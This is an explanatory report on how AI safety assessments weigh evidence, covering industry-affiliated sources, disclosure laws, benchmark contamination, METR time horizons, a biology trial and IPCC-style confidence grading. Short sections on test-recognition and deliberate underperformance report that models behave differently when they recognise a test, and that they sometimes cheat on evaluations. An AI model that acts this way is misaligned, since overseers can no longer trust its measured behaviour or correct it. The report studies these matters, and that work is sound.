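The International AI Safety Report puts an asterisk beside industry-affiliated references. Bengio and colleagues count a paper as industry-affiliated if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half its authors work at such companies. The asterisk lets readers see where a claim relies on industry evidence, and the writers don't have to judge anyone's motives.

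The asterisk says nothing about peer review or about other ways in which a source may depend on a company. The rule would classify some of the sources discussed so far as follows:

| Source | Asterisk? | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's technical report on Mythos Preview | Yes | Anthropic published it without peer review |
| Apple's paper on reasoning models | Yes | NeurIPS accepted it |
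| METR's October review of Anthropic's report | No | Anthropic could have vetoed it |
| The AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview | No | The institute needed access to an unreleased model |

The asterisk also doesn't account for funding. A paper by university researchers gets no asterisk if a company paid for the study, even if the researchers hope the company will fund them again.

Counting authors also creates an arbitrary boundary. A study by three company researchers and two academics gets an asterisk because 60 per cent of its authors work in the industry. Adding one more academic lowers that share to half and removes the asterisk, unless the company publishes the paper itself. The company may still have supplied the model, data and computing power.

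Readers would learn more about important findings from a short note on who ran the test, who controlled access to the model, and whether the company could block or edit the results. Writing one for every reference would be too much work, but an assessment has far fewer main findings than references.

### The objection to the UN panel

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) accuse the UN panel of inconsistency. The panel warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. But they argue that the panel's own claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them, and that the panel doesn't explain how it corrects for this. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism doesn't come from an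 opponent of having one.

One of their examples is weak. They mention METR's estimate of how fast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. METR needs companies' cooperation for some of its work, but it chooses the tasks and runs the tests itself, so the estimate is not a company's evaluation of its own model.

Company pages make up only 4 per cent of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's reference list, but that figure leaves out research papers by company staff. The 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, for example, counts as a preprint, although most of its authors worked at Google.

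Using such evidence isn't necessarily inconsistent. The panel's warning was about safety assessments, and claims about ability can be easier to check, as with the flaws in OpenBSD. But developers may exaggerate abilities to attract customers, so these claims need checking too, even when they sound like warnings.

The objection is strongest for the panel's box on cybersecurity, which cited no independent test and did not tell readers how much confidence to place in its sources. Better evidence was available before the panel reported in July, from Epoch AI's June review and probably also from the AI Security Institute's first tests. Citing both would have supported the claim that Mythos was a real advance and warned readers that the test networks had no active defences.

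Tucker and colleagues propose that the panel publish its method for assessing evidence and use calibrated language to state its confidence. This would address most of their objection without excluding companies. But it would not produce outside tests of models that companies keep to themselves, and the panel calls the institutions that could do such testing "embryonic".

### What companies have to disclose

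Companies used to publish system cards by choice. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, changed this for some of them in January 2026. The strictest duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

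SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. The law does not require specific tests or set a passing score, so companies can choose their own methods and still comply.

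Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company argued for a stronger version of the law. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that Anthropic has since written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. According to Zvi, Amodei defends the framework by saying the company needs flexibility. Anthropic also shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

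The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators. Much of this information goes to the EU's AI Office rather than to the public, so an assessment body can't cite it unless the company or the regulator releases it.

The US government's process for getting access to models before release is voluntary, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. The White House has announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but is not making it public, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79*. Outside experts therefore can't check whether its tests are any good.

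Companies have no common standard for reporting safety tests either. Ulurmak and Kurban found that companies use different procedures and scoring methods and allow attackers different numbers of attempts, which makes their results hard to compare. They recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance and recording the exact model version tested. In November, Anthropic also advised developers to report statistical uncertainty and enough detail for others to repeat a test.

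Both sets of recommendations are voluntary, as are the terms METR negotiated for its November review. Those terms go further than SB 53 in one respect. The law requires a company to describe what it has redacted, while METR could also tell readers whether its conclusions depended on the missing information.

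## What test scores and trials show about real ability and risk

Even an accurate, fully disclosed test score is only a record of what one model did on one set of tasks. Governments want to know other things, such as whether the model could replace a programmer or help somebody make a weapon. Getting from the score to an answer takes several inferences, each with its own assumption. Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of the questions on a written test of laboratory biology:

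| Inference | Assumption |
|---|---|
| It can answer other questions of this kind | It had not seen the answers in training |
| It knows more than a model that scored 93 per cent | The test is long and hard enough to separate them |
| It would treat users as it treated the testers | It behaves the same way when it recognises a test |
| It can help a novice do laboratory work | Answering written questions is close enough to giving useful help at the bench |
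| It makes a biological attack more likely | Attackers lacked knowledge, and not materials or practical skill |

Evidence for one assumption does little for the others. Keeping the questions secret, for example, protects the first inference but not the fourth.

### Answers seen in training

Contamination, the leak of test questions into training data, can make a weaker model outscore a stronger one. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of a test's questions without having seen them, but a fifth of the questions leaked and it memorized all their answers. It would score 100 per cent on that fifth and 60 per cent on the rest, or 68 per cent overall. It would then rank above a model that can solve 65 per cent and was not trained on any of the leaked questions.

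The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that test designers increasingly keep their questions private for this reason. In March 2026 METR (2026) checked whether its public tasks, about 15 per cent of the total, had affected its results. Leaving them out changed most models' 50 per cent time horizons by 5 to 10 per cent. But Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done so well on a few public tasks in AI research engineering.

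A handful of tasks accounted for almost five hours of Opus 4.6's reported ability. Contamination, meaning that the model had seen the tasks in training, could produce this pattern. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine because the model also does well on similar tasks elsewhere. Outsiders can't inspect the training data to check.

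### Tests that become too easy

The UN panel's report tracks the best scores on three difficult benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% | 45%, 16 months later | 55% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36% in 2023 | About 95% in 2026 | 5% |
| FrontierMath | 19% in January 2025 | 88% in 2026 | 12% |

When the panel reported, scores on Humanity's Last Exam could still rise a lot, but scores on GPQA Diamond could not. A test is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score of 95 per cent means about ten wrong answers, with a margin of error of roughly three percentage points either way. Two models a few points apart may be equally good. A few questions with faulty official answers would hardly have mattered when the best model scored 36 per cent, but they could now decide how the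 top models rank. Scores may stop rising because they are near the test's maximum, even while AI keeps improving.

New benchmarks often become saturated quickly. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation. The rate was 54.5 per cent for those more than five years old and 42.9 per cent for those less than two years old. They also cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks. Only 16 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest may be unable to tell whether a model's lead is due to chance.

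### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations in 2025. They warn that developers could therefore release a model without noticing a dangerous ability.

Suppose a model would break a safety rule in 10 per cent of real cases, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and always follows the rule in those tests. Testers would see it break the rule in only 2 per cent of tests. If its successor recognised 95 per cent of tests, the measured rate would fall to 0.5 per cent, although it behaved no better in real use. This makes it hard to interpret the AI Security Institute's finding that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested.

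A model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning for signs of this. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. This method works only if a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing, and Google's accidental penalty showed how easily training can weaken that connection.

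### From checkable tasks to real work

The evaluation gap is the difference between a model's performance on tests before release and its performance in real use. Part of the gap arises because tests can't check everything that matters in use. A programming benchmark, for example, may run a model's code and count it as correct if it works. But *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected about half of the code changes that had passed one such benchmark, because of poor quality or broken conventions.

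Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 35 per cent of research tasks lasting four to eight hours in October, up from 13 per cent in March. Success varied by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

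Naam compared OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with estimates extrapolated from METR's data. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 to 41 times as long as the companies' own. Some of that difference comes from the extrapolation and Naam's adjustments, but it is much too large to ignore. Tests can also understate what a model can do when evaluators elicit its abilities poorly.

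### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. The measure expresses a model's ability as an amount of human working time instead of a percentage.

METR begins with a set of tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the answer. The January 2026 version had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), about four software engineers typically attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29 per cent of the tasks,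 METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate.

Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the task's human time, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is *h*, because when *t* equals *h* the success rate is 1 ÷ 2. METR looks for the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the model's results. Claude Opus 4.5 originally had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, which together imply that *β* is about 0.58. The curve then predicts these success rates:

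| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

The model fails at some very short tasks and completes some that take a person all day, so the horizon is not a limit. It is also not the time a model can work alone, since models usually finish much faster than people.

Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, the points form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The method doesn't guarantee a straight line, because METR estimates the horizons without using release dates.

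From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about 196 days. METR found shorter doubling times with its January 2026 tasks, at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The older tasks gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so the choice of tasks explains some but not all of the apparent acceleration.

### Disputes over the time horizon

METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was double its estimate for the previous leader, released two months earlier. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy." The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there were too few failures to show the limit of its ability.

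The curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its record improves. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Failures on easy tasks had kept the curve shallow, which stretched it further into the long tasks. METR also corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

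Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR measured how long tasks take people by timing a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR admits that the times are noisy and estimates that a fifth of the experts' guesses at these times are wrong by more than a factor of four. It had valid human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

These errors affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would double too, but the growth from one model to the next would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. An error that grew with task length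 could distort the doubling time more. METR has acknowledged that if it misjudged its longest tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different set of tasks from METR's, estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure. Its estimated doubling time of 4.8 months is close to METR's recent estimates.

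Nguyen and Fithian point out that a longer task isn't always harder for AI. In METR's data, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for models than those that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the rise reported in the 2026 Safety Report, from less than 10 minutes to about half an hour, was measured on METR's tasks, most of it was probably in the range where extra length adds little difficulty, and the advance was smaller than it sounds.

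Estimates at 80 per cent success are less settled. METR found that other reasonable curves could double recent models' 80 per cent horizons. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues instead that METR's figures are about ten times too high because METR ignores how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. The same analysis found that the data fit both steady exponential growth, which would produce a horizon of 125 years between 2031 and 2033, and faster growth, which could produce one as early as 2028.

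Marcus's more basic objection, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, is that a measure requiring only 50 per cent success doesn't address reliability, which Marcus considers the technology's main problem. Replying to critics in January, METR (2026) agreed that some work needs success rates of 98 per cent or more. But measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2 per cent of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99 per cent, and every horizon would be zero.

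METR's tasks also differ from ordinary jobs. None involves working with other people or AI agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR concedes these points and reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. The METR researcher who wrote the reply still stands by the long-run rate of growth, but not by the exact horizon of any particular model. This is a fair reading of the evidence, and it means the doubling time the UN panel quoted is better supported than the Safety Report's half an hour.

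### METR's newest measures

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues estimated the time horizon of recent models at about a working week. It added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one judgement task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

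AI models are improving at some work that requires judgement. Faisal reports that METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. But there were few judgement tasks, and most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. The working-week figure is good evidence of rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers, but a government should not treat it as a measure of how much office work AI can take over.

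METR has also tried a measure that doesn't depend on passing or failing. The expenditure horizon, introduced in July 2026, is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model faster, where a 1 per cent gain costs about $2,500 in human work. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The human cost is very uncertain and the test covered only one task, but the measure can't saturate as long as further improvement is possible.

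### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that avoided several of the inferences in the first table by testing people instead of models. The researchers registered their plan in advance. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to have access to AI models or only to the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from genetic material.

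Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. AI models already did well on written biology tests, so the trial suggests that the fourth inference, from answering questions to helping someone do lab work, was the weak one.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence, because the groups should have differed only by chance in skill and motivation. But AI may still have helped, even though the trial found no significant difference. So few people finished that the data are compatible with AI lowering the completion rate by about nine percentage points or raising it by about six, which would nearly have doubled it. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks. In the most striking case, growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded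 compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a gap that just missed the usual standard of significance.

The trial therefore supports the conclusion that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks. It doesn't cover trained biologists or later models.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold concerns known types of weapon and the higher one novel types. This classification doesn't contradict the trial, partly because Opus 5.5 came out more than a year after it.

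A trial tests whether AI helps, while a company following a precautionary rule may add safeguards because it can't show that AI doesn't help. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, when tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Both findings could be true of the same model. The trial better shows how much help novices got. The threshold decision is a reason to take precautions with Opus 5.5, but it does not measure how many novices would succeed with it.

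A trial of Opus 5.5 would take months, and newer models would probably be available by the time it finished. Researchers could learn more by repeating the same trial every year or so. Each result would still be late, but governments could see whether the benefit to novices was growing, much as METR's repeated measurements of time horizons show a trend.

### What outside testers can see

Government institutes and non-profits can run the same tests on competing companies' models, including tests a company would rather avoid, but what they can learn depends on how much access they have.

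Anyone can test a public model, but only while the company offers it. When METR introduced its new tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access and free use of their models. METR gets most of its funding from private philanthropies and takes computing credits but no money from the major AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. It still needs the companies' permission to test unreleased models.

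Some checks require more than the ability to send a model questions. METR could look for deliberate underperformance in GPT-5 because it had access to the model's reasoning. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. The UN panel describes training a program to judge from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can use this method on a closed model only if the company lets them examine that activity.

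METR got its deepest access so far in 2026, when four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They reported on 5 November that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The most capable models in the study were unreleased, so outsiders could not have measured them. METR's update two weeks later did not include them because it covered only public models.

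Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it said could help competitors. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's warning that the redactions included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have the judgement of people who saw the evidence, but can't check how they reached it. Some internal figures are also poor measurements, even for people who have access to them. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but that figure came from informal polls and interviews.

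Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Mother Jones notes that such arrangements remain at the companies' discretion and fall far short of the independence expected of bank examiners. Government institutes often depend on companies' cooperation too, as Britain's did when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. The EU's AI Office has more legal power, because the AI Act lets it demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

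## How mixed evidence becomes a stated consensus

Studies of AI seldom all agree, and some questions have only one good study. An assessment body still has to agree on a statement that governments can use. Its wording depends partly on the evidence and partly on who makes the final decision about the text.

### Who has the last word

In the International AI Safety Report, the writers decide how to turn mixed evidence into a stated consensus. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues adopted comments from outside experts, government nominees, companies and civil society groups "where appropriate". Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for the text. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any other contributor or the governments that supported the work.

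Contributors therefore don't necessarily agree with every finding. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued for treating AI as a normal technology. With one person in charge, the team can settle arguments quickly, and readers know who is responsible for a mistake. But if the chair and lead writers all overlook a problem, reviewers can point it out but can't require them to fix it.

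The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are jointly responsible for its report. The panel describes the report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. Its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists, but when the report came out, the panel had not explained how many members must agree on a finding. If the threshold were three-quarters, ten members could reject a finding and it would still appear as consensus. The disclaimer that members may not endorse every point covers the whole report, so readers can't tell which findings members disputed.

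The IPCC has more elaborate procedures (IPCC, 2018). Experts review the first draft of each report, and experts and governments review the second. Two to four review editors per chapter, who neither wrote nor reviewed it, check that the authors deal with the comments. Authors must also record scientifically valid views that don't fit the consensus. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

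### The Himalayan glacier error

This review did not prevent the IPCC's best-known mistake. In 2007 its working group on the impacts of climate change wrote that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. In the next sentence, the group wrote that the glaciers would still cover 100,000 square kilometres that year. The claim that they would disappear came from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF.

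The error became a scandal in early 2010, and the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The IPCC had kept a detailed record of review comments and authors' replies, so the council could trace what had happened. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) reports that six experts reviewed the section in the first draft and none criticised it. In the second round, one reviewer noticed the contradiction, and the authors wrote in reply, "Missed to clarify this one". Another, Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University, cited research suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalayas were growing. The authors replied that they could not get hold of it. India's government asked for a supporting reference in the summary for policymakers. The writers cut and reworded that part of the summary, but the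 claim stayed in the chapter.

The reviewers had found the problem, but the authors and review editors had failed to act on it. In a statement that January, the IPCC (2010) admitted that the authors had not applied its standards of evidence properly. It said the error was in one paragraph of a 938-page volume, and it stood by its broader conclusion that losses of snow and ice would accelerate.

The glacier claim stayed in the report because nobody made the authors answer their reviewers, so adding more reviewers would not have corrected it. The council recommended that review editors summarise the most serious objections and that authors reply to each in detail. Authors could answer other substantive comments briefly and ignore editorial ones. An AI assessment could adopt this without losing much time, since serious objections are usually a small share of the comments. Publishing the replies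 would also let outsiders see which objections the authors rejected and why.

### The IPCC's rule for sources

The council did not want the IPCC to stop using grey literature. In the IPCC's third assessment, peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84 per cent of the references on physical science, 59 per cent of those on impacts and 36 per cent of those on cutting emissions. Much of the information on emissions is in company reports, industry journals and energy statistics. Journal and conference papers make up 40 per cent of the UN panel's references, which is closest to the IPCC's figure for emissions.

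Under the current rule, IPCC authors give priority to peer-reviewed work where it exists. They may use reports from governments, companies and research institutions, but they have an extra responsibility to check the quality of these sources. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information. The rule excludes blogs, social media, broadcasts and private communications. If a source isn't publicly available, the authors must supply a copy, and reviewers can ask to see it.

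Before the review, the IPCC also required authors to mark sources that had not been peer reviewed. The council found few such marks in the 2007 reports and asked for stricter enforcement. IISD's *Summary report, 11–14 October 2010* (2010) records that the IPCC adopted decisions on grey literature and uncertainty that October. The current rule puts all sources in one reference list and does not mention marking any of them, so readers have to trust that the authors did their checks.

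The ban on blogs would not suit AI assessments. It would allow Anthropic's technical report on Claude Mythos Preview but might exclude the post in which Mozilla's engineers counted their repairs to Firefox, which is better evidence of the number of repairs. Giving priority to peer-reviewed work would also resolve fewer questions than it does in climate science. More cautious journal articles were available on the glaciers, but there may be none on a model released two months ago.

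The duty to check every source would transfer more easily. *Information Retrieval for Climate Impact* (de Rijke, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the IPCC's 2022 report on impacts had 270 authors and drew on more than 34,000 papers and reports, or about 126 per author. The UN panel used roughly 340 separate works, or eight or nine per member. In three months, the members could have read them all and judged whether each one supported the sentence that cited it, though they could not have investigated the data behind all of them.

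The IPCC's procedure for correcting errors would also be useful. It covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. It would cover the UN panel's miscalculated figure for the rise in Firefox repairs, but not the FrontierMath score it reported, which was correct at publication and soon went out of date.

### How confidence language works

The council also found problems in how the IPCC expressed confidence. In the 2007 reports, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The working group on impacts gave this rating to a claim that by 2020 yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50 per cent. The claim relied on a few unpublished studies, and the words "up to" made it almost impossible to refute because any smaller fall would fit. The council warned that a high rating has little value if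 authors can get it by making a finding vague.

New guidance for authors followed in November 2010. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, separate two judgements. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research give consistent results, so ten papers that use the same data may count for less than three that use different data. The two ratings determine what the authors can say:

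| Ratings | What authors report |
|---|---|
| Robust evidence and high agreement | A level of confidence or a probability |
| Robust evidence or high agreement, but not both | A level of confidence or a probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
| Limited evidence and low agreement | The two ratings only |

For combinations in between, such as medium evidence and medium agreement, authors use their judgement. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and no longer stands for a probability. Authors express probabilities with a separate set of terms, in which "likely" means at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. They must explain in the chapter how they arrived at each rating, so that readers who disagree can find the step they dispute.

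Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down a personal judgement before the discussion begins.

### Three AI findings, graded

The method works for AI if the assessors first separate claims that often appear together. The table shows how a panel might grade findings on three subjects:

| Finding | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
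|---|---|---|---|
| The length of checkable software tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling in well under a year | Medium | High | High |
| Agents are improving as quickly at everyday research work | Limited | Low | None assigned |
| Mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent in a laboratory within weeks | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| The latest models would greatly help a novice make a biological weapon | Limited | Low | None assigned |
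| Employment of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI has fallen, relative to other occupations | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| AI caused most of that fall | Limited | Medium | Low |

The UN panel cites "one study" for the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. The evidence is stronger than that, because METR has repeated its measurements on new models and another group's tasks give a similar doubling time. But most of the data come from METR, which is a reason to rate the evidence as medium. Agreement is high because most critics dispute how long the tasks are, but not that the length is growing fast. Everyday research needs a separate grade because Naam found much slower growth in figures from OpenAI and Google.

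In biology, the randomised trial with novices supports the finding about mid-2025 models, but it didn't test later ones, so the question about the latest models still has no confidence rating. A panel could report with high confidence that several companies added safeguards as a precaution, but that wouldn't show what their models can do.

Governments should not read a missing grade as a sign of low risk. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report unlikely outcomes if they would be severe or irreversible. For biological weapons, a panel could describe the possible harm in detail while admitting that it can't say how likely that harm is.

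The two working papers that the UN panel cites on the labour market seem to conflict. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, which does not mean that 15 per cent of those jobs disappeared. If each group of occupations started with 100 young workers and the less exposed group grew to 110, a relative fall of 15 per cent would leave the exposed group with 93.5 (0.85 × 110), a loss of 6.5 jobs.

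Humlum and Vestergaard's finding of near-zero effects in Denmark could be correct even if young Danes had lost work, because an average across all ages can hide a change in a small group. If workers aged 22 to 25 held 8 per cent of the exposed jobs and 15 per cent of those workers lost theirs, total employment in those jobs would fall by only 1.2 per cent.

The UN panel suggests that institutional differences between Denmark and the United States explain the contrast. The evidence for this is limited because it comes from only two countries, studied with different research designs. Repeating the American analysis on young Danish workers would test this better. The cause of the American fall is also uncertain, since employers may have cut junior hiring for other reasons, such as higher interest rates. A panel could therefore have medium confidence that the fall occurred and low confidence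 that AI caused most of it.

Another panel might choose different grades, for instance by calling the evidence on task length robust because METR has measured so many models. But its members would then be arguing over how much one organisation's repeated measurements should count, which is easier to resolve than a general dispute over whether AI is advancing quickly.

### The case for showing disagreement

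Tucker and colleagues accuse the UN panel of smoothing over disagreements that it was mandated to document. They argue that forty experts from different fields and regions are bound to disagree, and that readers should be able to see where. They want the panel to say what counts as consensus, explain how it treats minority positions, and present competing views with the basis for each.

They also criticize the panel's choice of subjects. They think it gave much more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, and note that this matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members. Unless the panel explains how it ranked its subjects, readers can't tell whether the members judged these risks more important or simply knew more about them.

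There is, however, a good argument for a single agreed text. The panel aims to give UN member states a shared evidence base, and reports that most of them lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A government without its own specialists would struggle to choose between rival opinions, and lobbyists could quote whichever suited them. Bengio and colleagues also aim for a shared understanding of AI, and a British minister writes in a foreword to their report that the effort will build trust and enable adoption. Negotiators can also make more progress if they don't have to argue again about whether AI agents are improving.

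A shared baseline doesn't require unanimity, though. Governments can agree on what the American and Danish studies measured while knowing that economists interpret them differently. The InterAcademy Council accepted that IPCC authors need not give every reasonable view equal weight, or even describe it in full, but wanted them to document that they had considered the range of views. Otherwise authors may favour their own views without noticing. Some people told the council that IPCC authors had left out opposing views.

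Experts can also agree on a sentence because it is too broad to reject. The 2026 Safety Report, for example, treats everything from a slowdown to dramatic acceleration as plausible by 2030. Someone who thinks a slowdown has a 70 per cent chance could accept that, and so could someone who gives dramatic acceleration the same odds, though they would probably want very different policies.

Publishing the writers' individual estimates would reveal such differences. The UN panel could ask its 40 members for private estimates on a few main questions and publish the median and range. This would follow the IPCC's advice on avoiding overconfidence and probably take less time than negotiating a paragraph.

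### How experts forecast AI progress

Assessment bodies already use forecasts, usually by people outside their own teams. One method is a large survey. In December 2024, researchers surveyed over 1,000 AI specialists who had published at leading conferences. Surveys collect many opinions, but most respondents have no forecasting record that readers can check.

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose work Bengio and colleagues used, also runs a panel called LEAP. Its members forecast the answers to questions with a definite date and result, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of 2026. This makes it possible to compare AI experts' forecasts with those of the public and of superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events.

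Others calculate a date from a model of progress. In an influential 2020 report, *Biological Anchors*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system with human-level abilities, partly by comparing it with the human brain. Cotra then estimated when developers would have that much computation, allowing for more efficient training methods. The forecast centred on the 2050s.

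Such dates depend heavily on the assumed rate of growth. If developers need a million times more effective computation than they have, they will reach that level in about 12½ years at threefold annual growth, but in six years at tenfold growth. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that most of Cotra's disputed assumptions held up but that the final date was about 20 years too late. But that judgment is based on comparing an old forecast with newer ones, not with an event that has happened.

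### How recent forecasts turned out

In October 2026, Todd compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. The table gives some of the largest and smallest misses:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
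| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
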